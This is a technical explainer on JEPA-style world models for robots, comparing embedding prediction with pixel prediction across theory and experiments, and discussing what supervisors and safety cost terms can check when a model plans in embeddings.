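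Most world models use the next frame as the second copy, so the disturbance comes from changes between frames. This thoroughly disturbs flicker but not a fixed background, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, where the joint-embedding model keeps the nuisance.

In the one-number example, the unit-variance rule made the latent predictor favour the block. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, found a related bias in JEPAs that learn from a target encoder. They analysed how deep linear networks learn over time, in a simplified setting where JEPAs and masked autoencoders (which reconstruct hidden parts of the input) learn similar representations. The JEPAs were biased towards features with a high *regression coefficient*, meaning that a one-unit change in the input feature goes with a large change in the target. These coefficients are 0.9 for the signal, 0.5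 for the sway and 0 for the flicker, so the bias favours the block, though it would favour the sunlight even more. They also found that the bias is much weaker in shallow encoders than in deep ones.

### Can a model tell a random signal from noise?

The block's position is partly random, since 19% of its variance is new at each step. If a latent predictor drops whatever it can't predict, we might expect it to drop this random part along with the flicker.

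Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, prove that it can keep one without the other. A random nudge to the block affects where the block will be in the next frame, while a flicker of the lamp has no later effect. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The nuisance is *private* to each frame. For anyone who already knows the signal, it gives no further information about the context, such as earlier frames and actions.
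- The true signal and the model's predictions both follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian.
- Training reaches a perfect optimum, where the embedding keeps all the predictable information and exactly matches the assumed distribution.
- The contexts are varied enough to affect every part of the signal.
- The signal's randomness extends in every direction.

For Gaussian predictions, the true signal $s$ is then a linear function of the embedding plus a constant, $s = Az + b$. Mikulasch and Zenke call the third assumption the strongest. They tested the theorem on artificial observations, each consisting of 100 numbers that mixed up to 20 signal variables with 15 nuisance variables. Two methods of preventing collapse, one of them related to VICReg, recovered the signal with an average $R^2$ of at least 0.98. With a method related to SimCLR, a contrastive method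 for images, the $R^2$ fell to 0.44 for 20 signal variables.

The theorem guarantees that the embedding keeps the signal, but not that it saves capacity. If the embedding has more dimensions than the signal, the model can still store nuisance information in the extra ones. The theorem also counts a fixed background as signal rather than nuisance, because it can be predicted from the previous frame.

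### Embedding size and the amount of data

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive an upper limit on how much a planner loses by using a learned model. Two parts of this limit depend on the number of entries $k$ in the embedding. The *approximation error* measures what the embedding leaves out:

$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2(a)$$

Here $\sigma_i(a)$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of a matrix that records, for each pair of observations, how often one follows the other after action $a$. The approximation error shrinks as $k$ grows, while the *sample error*, which comes from having limited data, grows. Pixel prediction is the extreme case, with no approximation error and the largest sample error.

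When data is scarce, flicker can mislead a pixel predictor and cause sample error, even though it uses no capacity when data is unlimited. With only 100 training examples, chance correlations will appear to explain about $100/100 = 1$ unit of the flicker's variance, more than the 0.81 that the block really explains. With a million examples, they will appear to explain only about 0.0001.

The theory doesn't prove that pixel prediction is worse, because a higher upper limit on the loss doesn't mean a higher actual loss. For plans of several steps, it also assumes that the current observation and the action fully determine the next observation. This rules out the unpredictable flicker and leaf movement that motivate the capacity argument. The single-step result doesn't need that assumption. In a simulated task, however, Cui and colleagues found that embedding prediction had the clearest advantage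 when noise was strong and goals were distant.

A larger embedding doesn't necessarily contain more information. In the same paper's tests on Push-T, duplicating the embedding from the encoder's last layer raised planning success from 64.0% to only 68.0%. Adding an embedding from an early layer instead of the duplicate raised it to 77.3%.

### Slow features that don't matter

The most serious objection to the argument is that embedding prediction favours what is easy to predict, even when it is irrelevant, as the sunlight in the one-number example illustrates. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, prove that when the background is fixed, the model can end up ignoring everything except the background.

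If each recording has its own random background pattern that stays the same in every frame, the encoder can fill the embedding with values copied from the pattern, and the predictor can return its input unchanged. The prediction error is then zero. VICReg's variance and covariance terms are also zero, because the pattern varies randomly between recordings. This is the lowest possible loss, but the embedding contains no information about moving objects. This solution also minimises InfoNCE when the number of comparisons is unlimited.

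Sobal and colleagues tested this by training models on a million short videos of a single moving dot, then using linear probes to read the dot's position from the embeddings. When the background changed in every frame, JEPAs located the dot well, even without being retuned for stronger noise. Reconstruction models needed careful tuning to do as well. When the background stayed fixed within each video, the JEPAs failed, while the reconstruction models still worked unless the background was very bright. The researchers suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam video might learn cloud patterns instead of how traffic behaves.

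A bigger embedding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, trained LeWorldModel on a version of Pong in which six numbers describe all the positions and the score. The embedding had 192. They measured how well probes could read each feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average:

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
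|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWorldModel with SIGReg applied across time, tuned | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With the default settings, training removed information about the ball and bats that even a random encoder had kept. The model lost the bats although it received the actions that move them. Its embedding had 32 times as many numbers as it needed, so lack of room can't explain the loss. The encoder may have filled the spare numbers with different functions of the score instead, as in the sunlight example, though SIGReg's Gaussian target restricts this more than VICReg's terms do. Tuning helped a lot in Pong, but in a golf game the tuned LeWorldModel still lost the ball (0.909).

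MotionJEPA adds a task that the model can't solve with a slow feature. A second encoder embeds the difference between two consecutive frames, and a small network has to predict that embedding from the frames' ordinary embeddings. Subtraction cancels a fixed background, so the ordinary embeddings have to contain information about movement. Flicker remains after subtraction, though, and Karmann and colleagues tested their method on control tasks only with static backgrounds.

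Action prediction also counteracts the preference for slow features, but in Karmann and colleagues' test, a model that relied on it kept the bats and lost the ball and the score. Sobal and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which different levels represent fast and slow features. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) calls the preference for slow features an unsolved problem. In that study, adding a fixed noise pattern to each recording left linear probes unable to read the robot's hand or a cube from LeWorldModel's embeddings.

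### Don't reconstruction models compress images too?

Another objection is that the argument compares embedding prediction with an outdated alternative. Many models that generate images predict a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels, and a decoder produces the picture only at the end. GAIA-1, a world model for driving that predicts compressed tokens, sits between pixel reconstruction and embedding prediction in Kim's ordering.

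This objection is right about the size of the saving. In the one-number example, the fair comparison is between the one number the latent predictor needs and the three an autoencoder needs before it includes the block, not the 150,000 in an image. With three numbers, the autoencoder keeps everything, and a predictor trained on its output can still learn how the block moves.

But an autoencoder first discards the details that change the pixels least. If it has room for only one or two numbers, it keeps the flicker and perhaps the sway but loses the block, which no later predictor can recover. Compression does keep faint, slow features from taking up room, since the autoencoder would discard the patch of sunlight first, but a large, slow background would still take up room.

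### Small, rare details

Some small, hard-to-predict details matter a great deal. Suppose a warning lamp on the robot covers 5 by 5 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, and lights up in one frame out of a thousand. The lit lamp accounts for about one in two million pixel values, so a pixel predictor can miss it every time with almost no effect on its loss. The lamp's size doesn't affect a latent predictor with the unit-variance rule, but if the lamp lights without warning, training gives the model as little incentive to keep it as to keep flicker.

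An unpredictable detail can still be worth keeping if it helps to predict something else. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained JEPA chooses features as a set. Among the sets $S$ that fit the embedding, it keeps the one whose present values $Y_t(S)$ give the most information about its own next values:

$$\max_S\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

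In their example, a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current colour. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move helps predict its own next value, so each feature alone provides zero bits of predictive information. Together they provide one bit, because the light's colour predicts the cyclist's next move. In experiments with simple image sequences, an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the embedding as it became more useful for predicting other features.

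The same reasoning applies to the warning lamp if the arm visibly stops after the lamp lights, but not if the lamp affects only the reward. Levy and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Pendharkar in which a randomly changing cue determined which action earned a reward. The training loss didn't include the reward, and probes could barely read the cue from the embedding.

Designers can add a reward loss, as in EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, or train the model to reconstruct a chosen feature. Levy and colleagues found that this kind of added loss also strengthens features predictively linked to the chosen one and weakens competing features. But either the designer has to know in advance which detail matters, or the recordings have to contain enough rewards that depend on it. If the lamp lights in one frame in a thousand, the recordings may contain few such rewards.

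## What do experiments comparing embedding and pixel prediction show?

If a robot does better with a model that predicts embeddings than with one that generates images, the reason may be a difference in training data, network size, computing time or planner. A fair test keeps all four the same and changes only what the model learns to predict. None of the comparisons below fully meets this standard, though some come close.

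A win for embedding prediction could also have three different explanations:

- **Prediction instead of copying.** An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce an image it has just received. An encoder that has to work out hidden or future content may learn more about objects and movement, whether its targets are pixels or embeddings.
- **Embedding targets instead of pixel targets.** An embedding can leave out unpredictable detail, which in theory saves capacity.
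- **Cheaper search.** If each prediction takes less time, a planner can compare more plans, even if the predictions are no more accurate.

Comparing V-JEPA with an autoencoder can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of using embeddings as targets, because the autoencoder copies its input instead of predicting hidden parts and also uses pixels as targets. VideoMAE, a video encoder, is a more informative comparison because it also trains on videos with parts hidden, but it predicts the missing pixels instead of their embeddings.

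Most of the image generators in these tests predict an autoencoder's compressed vectors, which means that many of the tests compare two kinds of embedding rather than embeddings with pixels.

### V-JEPA 2-AC against Cosmos

Only one of these comparisons tests both kinds of model by having them plan for a physical robot. The V-JEPA 2-AC team fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, on the Droid robot recordings and gave it the same type of planner as their own model, also with ten rounds of search for each movement. The success counts are out of ten trials, all in Lab 2.

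| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per round | 80 | 800 |
| Planning time per movement | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 8 | 10 |
| Grasp a cup | 0 | 6 |
| Grasp a box | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0 | 8 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0 | 5 |

The difference in success rates on placing the cup, 80% against 0%, is too large to be chance, even with only ten trials. The models tied on grasping the box.

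The test doesn't show why V-JEPA 2-AC won. Cosmos has 7 billion weights and was trained on 20 million hours of video, while V-JEPA 2-AC has about 1.3 billion weights and an encoder trained on just over a million hours. V-JEPA 2-AC also used 800 samples per round, compared with 80 for Cosmos. Its designers didn't report a run with 80 samples, so it may have won because its predictions were better or because its planner searched more widely. Giving Cosmos 800 samples would have taken about 40 minutes per movement. As far as the designers knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team with more experience might get better results with it.

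The difference in speed is clearer. V-JEPA 2-AC was 150 times faster, taking about 0.002 seconds to evaluate each action where Cosmos took about 0.3. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is much smaller than Cosmos and computes the next embedding in one pass, while Cosmos, a diffusion model, needs many refinement steps. A smaller state can't explain the difference, because V-JEPA 2-AC's embeddings are larger than the frames. Drawing images can't explain it either, because the planner scored Cosmos's predictions in Cosmos's own compressed space.

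*LaLa-World* (2026) provides a better-controlled test of speed. It compares a model that predicts embeddings with one that generates images. The two models use the same encoder and training data, and take the same written instructions as their actions. Both predicted plausible futures, but the embedding model needed less time to plan.

### The same predictor with different encoders

Another approach keeps the predictor and changes only the encoder. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained the same diffusion model on embeddings from each of six frozen encoders. They used the same data (about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm), training settings and number of vectors per frame each time. Three encoders came from autoencoders. The other three were V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO (a relative of DINOv2) and SigLIP 2 (which learned by matching images with captions).

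In one test, the planner received the start and end of a real movement and had to work out the four actions in between. Its error was 0.54 to 0.66 with the autoencoders, 0.52 with SigLIP 2, 0.47 with Web-DINO and 0.42 with V-JEPA 2.1. SigLIP 2 and Web-DINO learned from still images, so an encoder can beat the autoencoders without having learned to predict video.

Embedding size may explain part of the gap. V-JEPA 2.1 uses 1,024 numbers per vector, while the autoencoders use 16 or 32. When Nilaksh and colleagues compressed V-JEPA's vectors to 96 numbers, its four-action error rose to 0.55, no better than the best autoencoder's. Its single-action error was still slightly lower (0.089 versus 0.097). The larger vectors helped here, though supporters of compact embeddings might expect the opposite.

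They also ran a robot policy, OpenVLA, inside each world model and had two vision-language models judge the resulting videos. The judges rated the policy successful in 34% of trials with V-JEPA 2.1 and in 17% to 24% with the autoencoders. This result is harder to interpret, because a world model that wrongly shows the robot succeeding would also score well. The gap narrowed with a larger diffusion model, and one of the autoencoders produced the most realistic video by two standard measures. But the autoencoders were still worse for recovering single actions.

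The two groups also tended to fail in different ways. Models built on autoencoders sometimes changed what an object was, for example by inventing a towel or a basket. Models built on the other encoders more often made geometric errors, such as not opening a drawer far enough.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA Policy*, found a much larger difference when the surroundings changed. Their system learns to predict future embeddings and generate actions at the same time, so it doesn't search over plans. They swapped the encoder and kept the demonstrations, the other networks, the training budget and the size of the embedding grid the same. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, and LIBERO-Plus, which alters its scenes.

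| Encoder | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Changed textures only | Rearranged objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder from the video generator Wan 2.2 | 92.6% | 46.4% | 10.1% | 73.4% |
| DINOv2 | 94.9% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 73.1% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 79.1% |

With the autoencoder, the controller's success collapsed when textures changed but not when objects moved. This is consistent with the idea that training an encoder to copy pixels makes the controller depend on surface appearance. However, the V-JEPA encoder is twice as large as the autoencoder's and learned from different data, so the training objective may not fully explain the difference.

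### Hidden pixels or hidden embeddings?

Two studies compare V-JEPA with versions of VideoMAE, and they reach quite different results.

Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant: Prediction over Reconstruction*, tested how well probes could recover a robot's action from the embeddings of ten models. They scored the probes by $R^2$, which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average action. They tested each encoder frozen, then fine-tuned it to predict actions and trained a new probe.

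| Encoder | Original training | Frozen | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict hidden embeddings in video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Predict hidden pixels in video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | Match images with captions | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Web-DINO | Match embeddings of altered images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos autoencoder | Copy images | −0.36 | −0.29 |

Both video encoders did far better than the autoencoder, but the choice between pixel and embedding targets made little difference. VideoMAE was slightly ahead before fine-tuning. In a stricter comparison with equal numbers of updates, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.86 and VideoMAE 0.83. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for prediction over copying than for embeddings over pixels. Yeom and colleagues warn that the models differ in data and architecture, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

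The frozen scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The table covers only four held-out tasks, and across all 26, V-JEPA 2's score fell to about zero and VideoMAE's to −0.19. SigLIP 2 and Web-DINO did much worse here than in Nilaksh and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because this probe averages all the patches of an image into one vector, which discards much of the information about where things are.

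A low probe score doesn't necessarily mean a poor world model. In the same study, a model that generates pixels by diffusion scored 0.26 when it didn't receive the robot's actions and −0.32 when it did. This may be because a model that receives the action as an input depends less on storing it in the image embedding. High scores didn't guarantee better control either. The researchers fine-tuned an existing robot policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, to match embeddings from several encoders, and none of the versions clearly beat the ordinary policy in altered scenes (65.0% to 69.0% success, compared with 68.7%).

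In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of encoder made a large difference to planning. They froze four video encoders of about 300 million weights each and trained an identical small predictor on each. The same planner then used the predictors to open a drawer and close a door in simulation. The team also tested the planner on corrupted images and on a new task, opening a window.

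| Encoder | Original training | Clean images | Corrupted images | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Hidden embeddings | 98% | 46% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Hidden embeddings | 97% | 22% | 85% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Hidden pixels | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | Captions, then hidden embeddings | 32% | 7% | 12.5% |

The results under corruption cover 180 trials per encoder, so the gap between the V-JEPA models and the others isn't due to chance. A search that takes less compute can't explain the gap, because every encoder got the same number of samples and the V-JEPA models' embeddings were no smaller overall.

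One control experiment replaced the trained predictor with an untrained one. V-JEPA 2's successes at opening the drawer fell from 30 of 30 trials to zero, but it still closed the door in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before. Closing the door therefore hardly needed a world model on clean images, but it did on snowy ones, where the same change reduced V-JEPA 2.1's successes from 28 to zero.

Planning succeeded 98% of the time with V-JEPA 2.1 and 35% with VideoMAEv2, but more accurate predictions may not be the main reason. After five predicted steps, as far ahead as the planner looked, probes located the object with an average error of 19 mm for V-JEPA 2.1 and 22 mm for VideoMAEv2. That small difference seems unlikely to explain the gap in success rates. The planner scores plans by the distance between embeddings, and distances between V-JEPA embeddings may track progress on the task better.

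VideoPrism planned about as badly as VideoMAEv2, even though part of its training consists of predicting embeddings of hidden patches. This is evidence against concluding that embedding targets are simply better. The encoders also learned from different videos, which could explain some of the differences in their results. In Alrasheed and colleagues' recognition tests, the original V-JEPA did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 after learning from about a tenth as much data. That makes the amount of data a less likely explanation, but the kind of data could still matter. The planner also followed a series of goal images from an expert's demonstration, so the success rates would probably be lower with only a final goal image.

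### Changing the training objective of one model

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) avoids many of these problems by starting every run from the same autoencoder. The researchers fine-tuned it on robot video, either for reconstruction alone or for reconstruction plus an added objective. Then they froze it and trained the same diffusion world model on its embeddings. They stopped each fine-tuning run when the autoencoder reached a set reconstruction error, so every version could reconstruct images about equally well.

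The table gives the squared pixel error of the world model's predictions, multiplied by 1,000. "Two steps" means the diffusion model refined each prediction twice instead of ten times.

| Added objective | Autoencoder updates | Familiar setting | New setting | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,400 | 11.65 | 33.87 | 15.95 |
| Predict future pixels | 8,900 | 11.43 | 34.23 | 14.53 |
| Pick out the future embedding (contrastive) | 96,000 | 11.17 | 31.23 | 12.38 |
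| Predict the future embedding | 156,500 | 11.30 | 29.14 | 12.36 |

Predicting future embeddings reduced the error by 14% in new settings and by 3% in familiar ones, while predicting future pixels barely helped. Because both methods predict the future, this is some of the best evidence that the benefit depends partly on what the model predicts.

But the embedding version needed almost 18 times as many updates as the pixel version to reach the same reconstruction error, and the extra training on robot video may have helped by itself. The gap also depends on the measure. The two versions had almost the same perceptual image error in new settings (0.298 and 0.300), though the error was clearly lower for embedding prediction with two steps (0.160 versus 0.199).

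In a further experiment, Scardecchia and Yang trained every version for 80,000 updates and used a decoder that could also draw on an earlier frame. Adding embedding prediction still reduced the error in new settings, from 31.5 to 27.5, but slightly increased it in familiar ones. An objective that predicts the action from two consecutive embeddings helped about as much in new settings (27.9). So an encoder can gain most of the benefit without predicting embeddings, as long as its training relates one frame to the next. This comparison didn't include pixel prediction.

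The same experiment tested whether the world models could be used to evaluate robot policies. It ran three policies inside each model and compared their success there with their success on real robots. With ten refinement steps, the correlation was 0.49 for reconstruction alone and 0.62 with embedding prediction, a difference within the margin of error. With only two steps, which is faster, it was 0.15 for reconstruction alone and 0.67 with embedding prediction, so embedding prediction made fast predictions more useful for evaluating policies. Each figure comes from a single training run.

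These models combine embedding prediction with reconstruction, so their results aren't evidence for dropping pixel prediction altogether. In a small artificial test with two useful variables and 100 noisy ones, the combination made the next embedding almost 50 times easier to predict than reconstruction alone did, and it reconstructed the input nearly as well.

The simulated point-mass task by Cui and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the closest to a fair test for a planner. Both models use the same network and predict three steps ahead, but one predicts embeddings and the other predicts raw observations. The gap between them was largest when a goal took about 25 planning decisions to reach. However, each planner also measures its distance from the goal in the form its model predicts, either embeddings or raw observations, so noise can distort the scoring of plans as well as the predictions.

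### The case for keeping visual detail

The strongest evidence for pixel prediction comes from agents that learned difficult tasks inside models that generate images. DIAMOND, which Eloi Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts Atari screens directly in pixels. They compared it with IRIS, an earlier agent that compresses each screen into a few tokens. In the game Asterix, IRIS's predictions sometimes switched an enemy to a reward and back. These errors change only a few pixels, but they train the agent to run into enemies. DIAMOND avoided many such errors and had a mean normalised score of 1.46, compared with about 1.05 for IRIS.

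That result shows that compression can lose small details that matter. But it isn't evidence against latent self-prediction, because IRIS's tokens come from an autoencoder. The direct test is JEDI, the version of DIAMOND that predicts embeddings. Its mean score was nearly the same as DIAMOND's, but it did worse in many of the games where DIAMOND was strong, so it may still lose detail in some games.

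Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practising in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent succeeded in under 1% of attempts, but none of the JEPAs described so far has completed a task nearly as long. Dreamer 4 learns its embeddings by reconstructing partly hidden frames, and it predicts future frames in that compressed space. Its success therefore shows that pixel targets can support long tasks, but not that embedding targets would have done worse.

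Yeom and colleagues ran their probe tests on a much smaller, unofficial reproduction of Dreamer 4. It scored −0.04, which is weak evidence of how the original would score.

Newer robot systems also build on image and video generators. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, ImageWAM, which adapts an image-editing model, succeeded 83.1% of the time, while FastWAM, which adapts a video generator, succeeded 51.5%. The basic version of V-JEPA Policy reached 79.3% with a fifth as many weights as ImageWAM. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 91.5% by training its predictor on extra robot videos with written instructions but no actions. ImageWAM's result differs far more from FastWAM's than from that of the basic V-JEPA Policy, so the choice between pixels and embeddings probably isn't the main factor here.

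On a physical two-armed robot, FastWAM and the basic V-JEPA Policy performed almost equally. FastWAM cleaned up a table in 12 of 20 trials and V-JEPA Policy in 11, and each put saucers in a rack in 7 of 20. With the extra videos, V-JEPA Policy succeeded in 15 table trials and 17 saucer trials. But PRTS, a policy trained on a large amount of robot action data, succeeded in 20 and 19.

### Which explanations can the results separate?

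The evidence is clearest on speed. Faster planning comes mainly from smaller predictors, fewer vectors and fewer refinement steps, and embedding prediction doesn't guarantee any of these. DINO-WM, for example, predicts embeddings but plans slowly because it needs a grid of them for each frame. An image generator can be almost as fast as an embedding model if it doesn't have to produce the predicted images. FastWAM skips this step when it controls a robot, and takes 203 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 178 for V-JEPA Policy.

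Autoencoders trained only to copy images are also fairly clearly a poor basis for control. They did worst, or close to it, in all three studies that compared them with other kinds of encoder. But these results don't establish that learning to predict made the other encoders better. SigLIP 2 worked well for planning without learning to predict video, and the autoencoders were smaller than most of the encoders they were compared with.

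Experiments haven't settled whether embedding targets work better than pixel targets, because V-JEPA 2, which predicts embeddings, and VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, nearly tied in one study and were far apart in the other. Adrien Bardes and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison when they introduced V-JEPA in 2024, training the same network on the same videos with each kind of target. The network trained on embedding targets was about five points more accurate at recognising everyday actions in YouTube clips, but had almost no advantage on Something-Something v2, where recognising motion matters most. The researchers didn't test planning, so their result doesn't show which kind of target would make a robot more successful.

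## What can a person no longer see when a model plans in embeddings?

The comparisons above measure how often a robot succeeds, but a person supervising the robot also wants to know what the model predicts before the arm moves. For example, two models could each plan one step for the arm that pushes a block into a corner. Both use embeddings of 256 numbers and the same planner, but only one has a decoder left from training.

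### One planning step, with and without a decoder

Both planners search over sequences of five moves, as in the earlier example, and score each sequence by the distance between its final embedding and the goal's. If the best plan has a distance of 0.8 and the runner-up 1.1, either planner can pick the best one without a decoder.

The supervisor can use a decoder to turn the best plan's five predicted embeddings into five images. The images might show the block sliding into the corner, or the arm knocking over a glass on the way. They might also show the block vanishing halfway, which would reveal a mistake in the model. Without a decoder, the supervisor has only the five vectors and can't see any of these events in them.

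| What the supervisor can check | With a decoder | Without a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Current image and goal photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Planned actions | Yes, as movements | Yes, as movements |
| Predicted outcome | Five images | Five vectors |
| Distance to goal, or reward and value if the model has them | Numbers, which the supervisor can compare with the images | Numbers only |
| Prediction error after the move | Predicted image next to the real one | Distance between two vectors |

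A person can still learn a good deal from the planned actions. An ordinary geometry program that has the arm's dimensions and joint angles can compute the gripper's path and reject one that leaves the table. But it can't compute what the block or the glass will do, which the world model has to predict.

The distance is much less informative, because 0.8 has no unit. It could mean the block stops a centimetre short, or the arm has left the block behind, as in the earlier example. *LePlanner* (2026), which introduces a controller for world models, describes its planning objective as "a distance between vectors no one can look at". A predicted reward has a clearer meaning, but it is also a single number, so if it is low, the supervisor can't tell whether the block will miss the corner or the glass will break.

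LeCun (2022) acknowledged this drawback when he proposed the architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*: "With JEPA, we lose the ability to generate outputs". Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, describes the same drawback from a supervisor's point of view: a JEPA lacks the "visual verification pathway" of models that generate images.

### Three different losses

The missing picture is the easiest loss to repair, because researchers can train a decoder to turn embeddings into images after the model itself is trained. *LePlanner* trained one for each environment and used it only for diagnosis. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses such a decoder to narrow down why a planner fails. If both the real and the predicted embeddings decode into recognisable images, a complete loss of visual information is probably not the cause.

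The loss is more serious when the embedding doesn't contain a fact at all. The encoder may have dropped it, or the camera may never have recorded it. If two situations have the same embedding, any network that reads only the embedding, whether a decoder, a probe or a language model, gives the same output for both, so a better decoder doesn't help.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The robot would leave the pan in place unless a safety filter, which monitored the world model's state, overrode it. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The world model was a version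 of Dreamer, which has a decoder because it learns by reconstruction, but the decoder didn't make up for the temperature information missing from the ordinary camera's images.

The loss can also be partial. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that velocities read from models trained on images had median errors roughly 2 to 15 times larger than those read from models trained on the simulator's true state.

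The third loss is that when a post-hoc decoder produces a convincing image from an embedding, a person can't tell how much of the image came from the embedding and how much from the decoder's own training. The decoder learns which images usually go with an embedding, so it can fill gaps with details that the embedding doesn't contain. Liu calls this the *attribution problem*. It also applies to fluent descriptions from an attached language model.

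### An intact cup and a cracked one

Suppose an encoder gives an intact cup and a cracked cup exactly the same embedding $z$. In the decoder's training images, 90% of the cups with this embedding are intact. (The numbers are invented, but the results follow from how decoders learn.) Take a pixel on the line of the crack, with a brightness of 200 if the cup is intact and 100 if it is cracked. A decoder trained on squared error chooses the brightness $v$ that minimises

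$$0.9\,(v-200)^2 + 0.1\,(v-100)^2,$$

which is $v = 190$. It therefore draws a faint crack, with a tenth of the real contrast, in every picture of either cup. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, attribute the blur in predicted images to the same averaging. With absolute error instead of squared error, the decoder would draw the median, 200, and never show a crack.

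A generative decoder, such as a diffusion model, draws one realistic image at random from those that fit the embedding. If it samples correctly, it draws an intact cup nine times in ten and a sharply cracked one the tenth time, whichever cup is on the table. Out of 100 cups, it will draw about nine intact cups as cracked and nine of the ten cracked cups as intact. The supervisor learns nothing about the crack from these pictures:

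$$P(\text{cracked} \mid \text{picture}, z) = P(\text{cracked} \mid z) = 0.1$$

The pictures are wrong for about 18 cups in 100, whereas a supervisor who ignored them and always guessed "intact" would be wrong for only 10.

The sharp picture is probably more dangerous than the one with the faint crack, because it looks like evidence about this particular cup, while the faint crack at least suggests uncertainty. A careful supervisor could draw 100 samples from the same embedding. About ten would show a crack, which would reveal that the embedding doesn't determine whether the cup is cracked. But the 10% comes from the decoder's training images, so the decoder would still draw a crack one time in ten in a kitchen where half the cups are cracked.

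Training the decoder together with the encoder makes this failure less likely, because the reconstruction loss is then lower if the encoder gives the two cups different embeddings. The difference in loss is small if the crack covers few pixels.

### Safety terms computed on predicted states

LeCun's plan for safety doesn't depend on a person looking at pictures. In his 2022 proposal, the agent adds up a cost over the predicted states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ of each plan and searches for the plan with the lowest total:

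$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are *intrinsic costs*, which the designers build in and training can't change. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are learned estimates of future intrinsic costs. LeCun argues that the intrinsic costs must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) lists a "guardrail objective" made up of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and AMI Labs now describes planning "subject to safety guardrails".

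This approach is attractive because the program checks every candidate plan before the robot moves. In the talk that Language Log transcribed, LeCun contrasts systems that are safe by design with language models, which depend on fine-tuning.

But a cost term can depend only on what the embedding contains. Suppose one term should assign a cost of 100 to pouring boiling water into a cracked cup and 0 to pouring it into an intact one. Both cups have the same embedding $z$, so the term must assign them the same cost, and no weighting of the cost terms can make the planner treat them differently. The most accurate single cost is the average, which is 10 if one cup in ten is cracked. If the task term assigns a cost of 20 to leaving a cup empty, the planner fills every cup, including the cracked ones. If it assigns 5, the planner fills none.

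LeCun notes that inputs with the same embedding have "identical energies", where the energy is the model's prediction error. He counts this as an advantage because it lets the encoder ignore irrelevant detail. Any safety cost computed from the embedding would also be the same for those inputs, though this is an inference from his paper.

LeCun suggests training extra networks to predict chosen facts from the predictor's output, so that the embedding keeps those facts. But the designers have to know in advance that cracks matter.

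Sometimes the embedding also has to contain the causes of a hazard. In a second experiment by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. The researchers made camera-only robots safer by using the extra sensors during training, or by adjusting the warning threshold to the model's error rate. Both methods made the robot more cautious, much like the planner that fills no cups.

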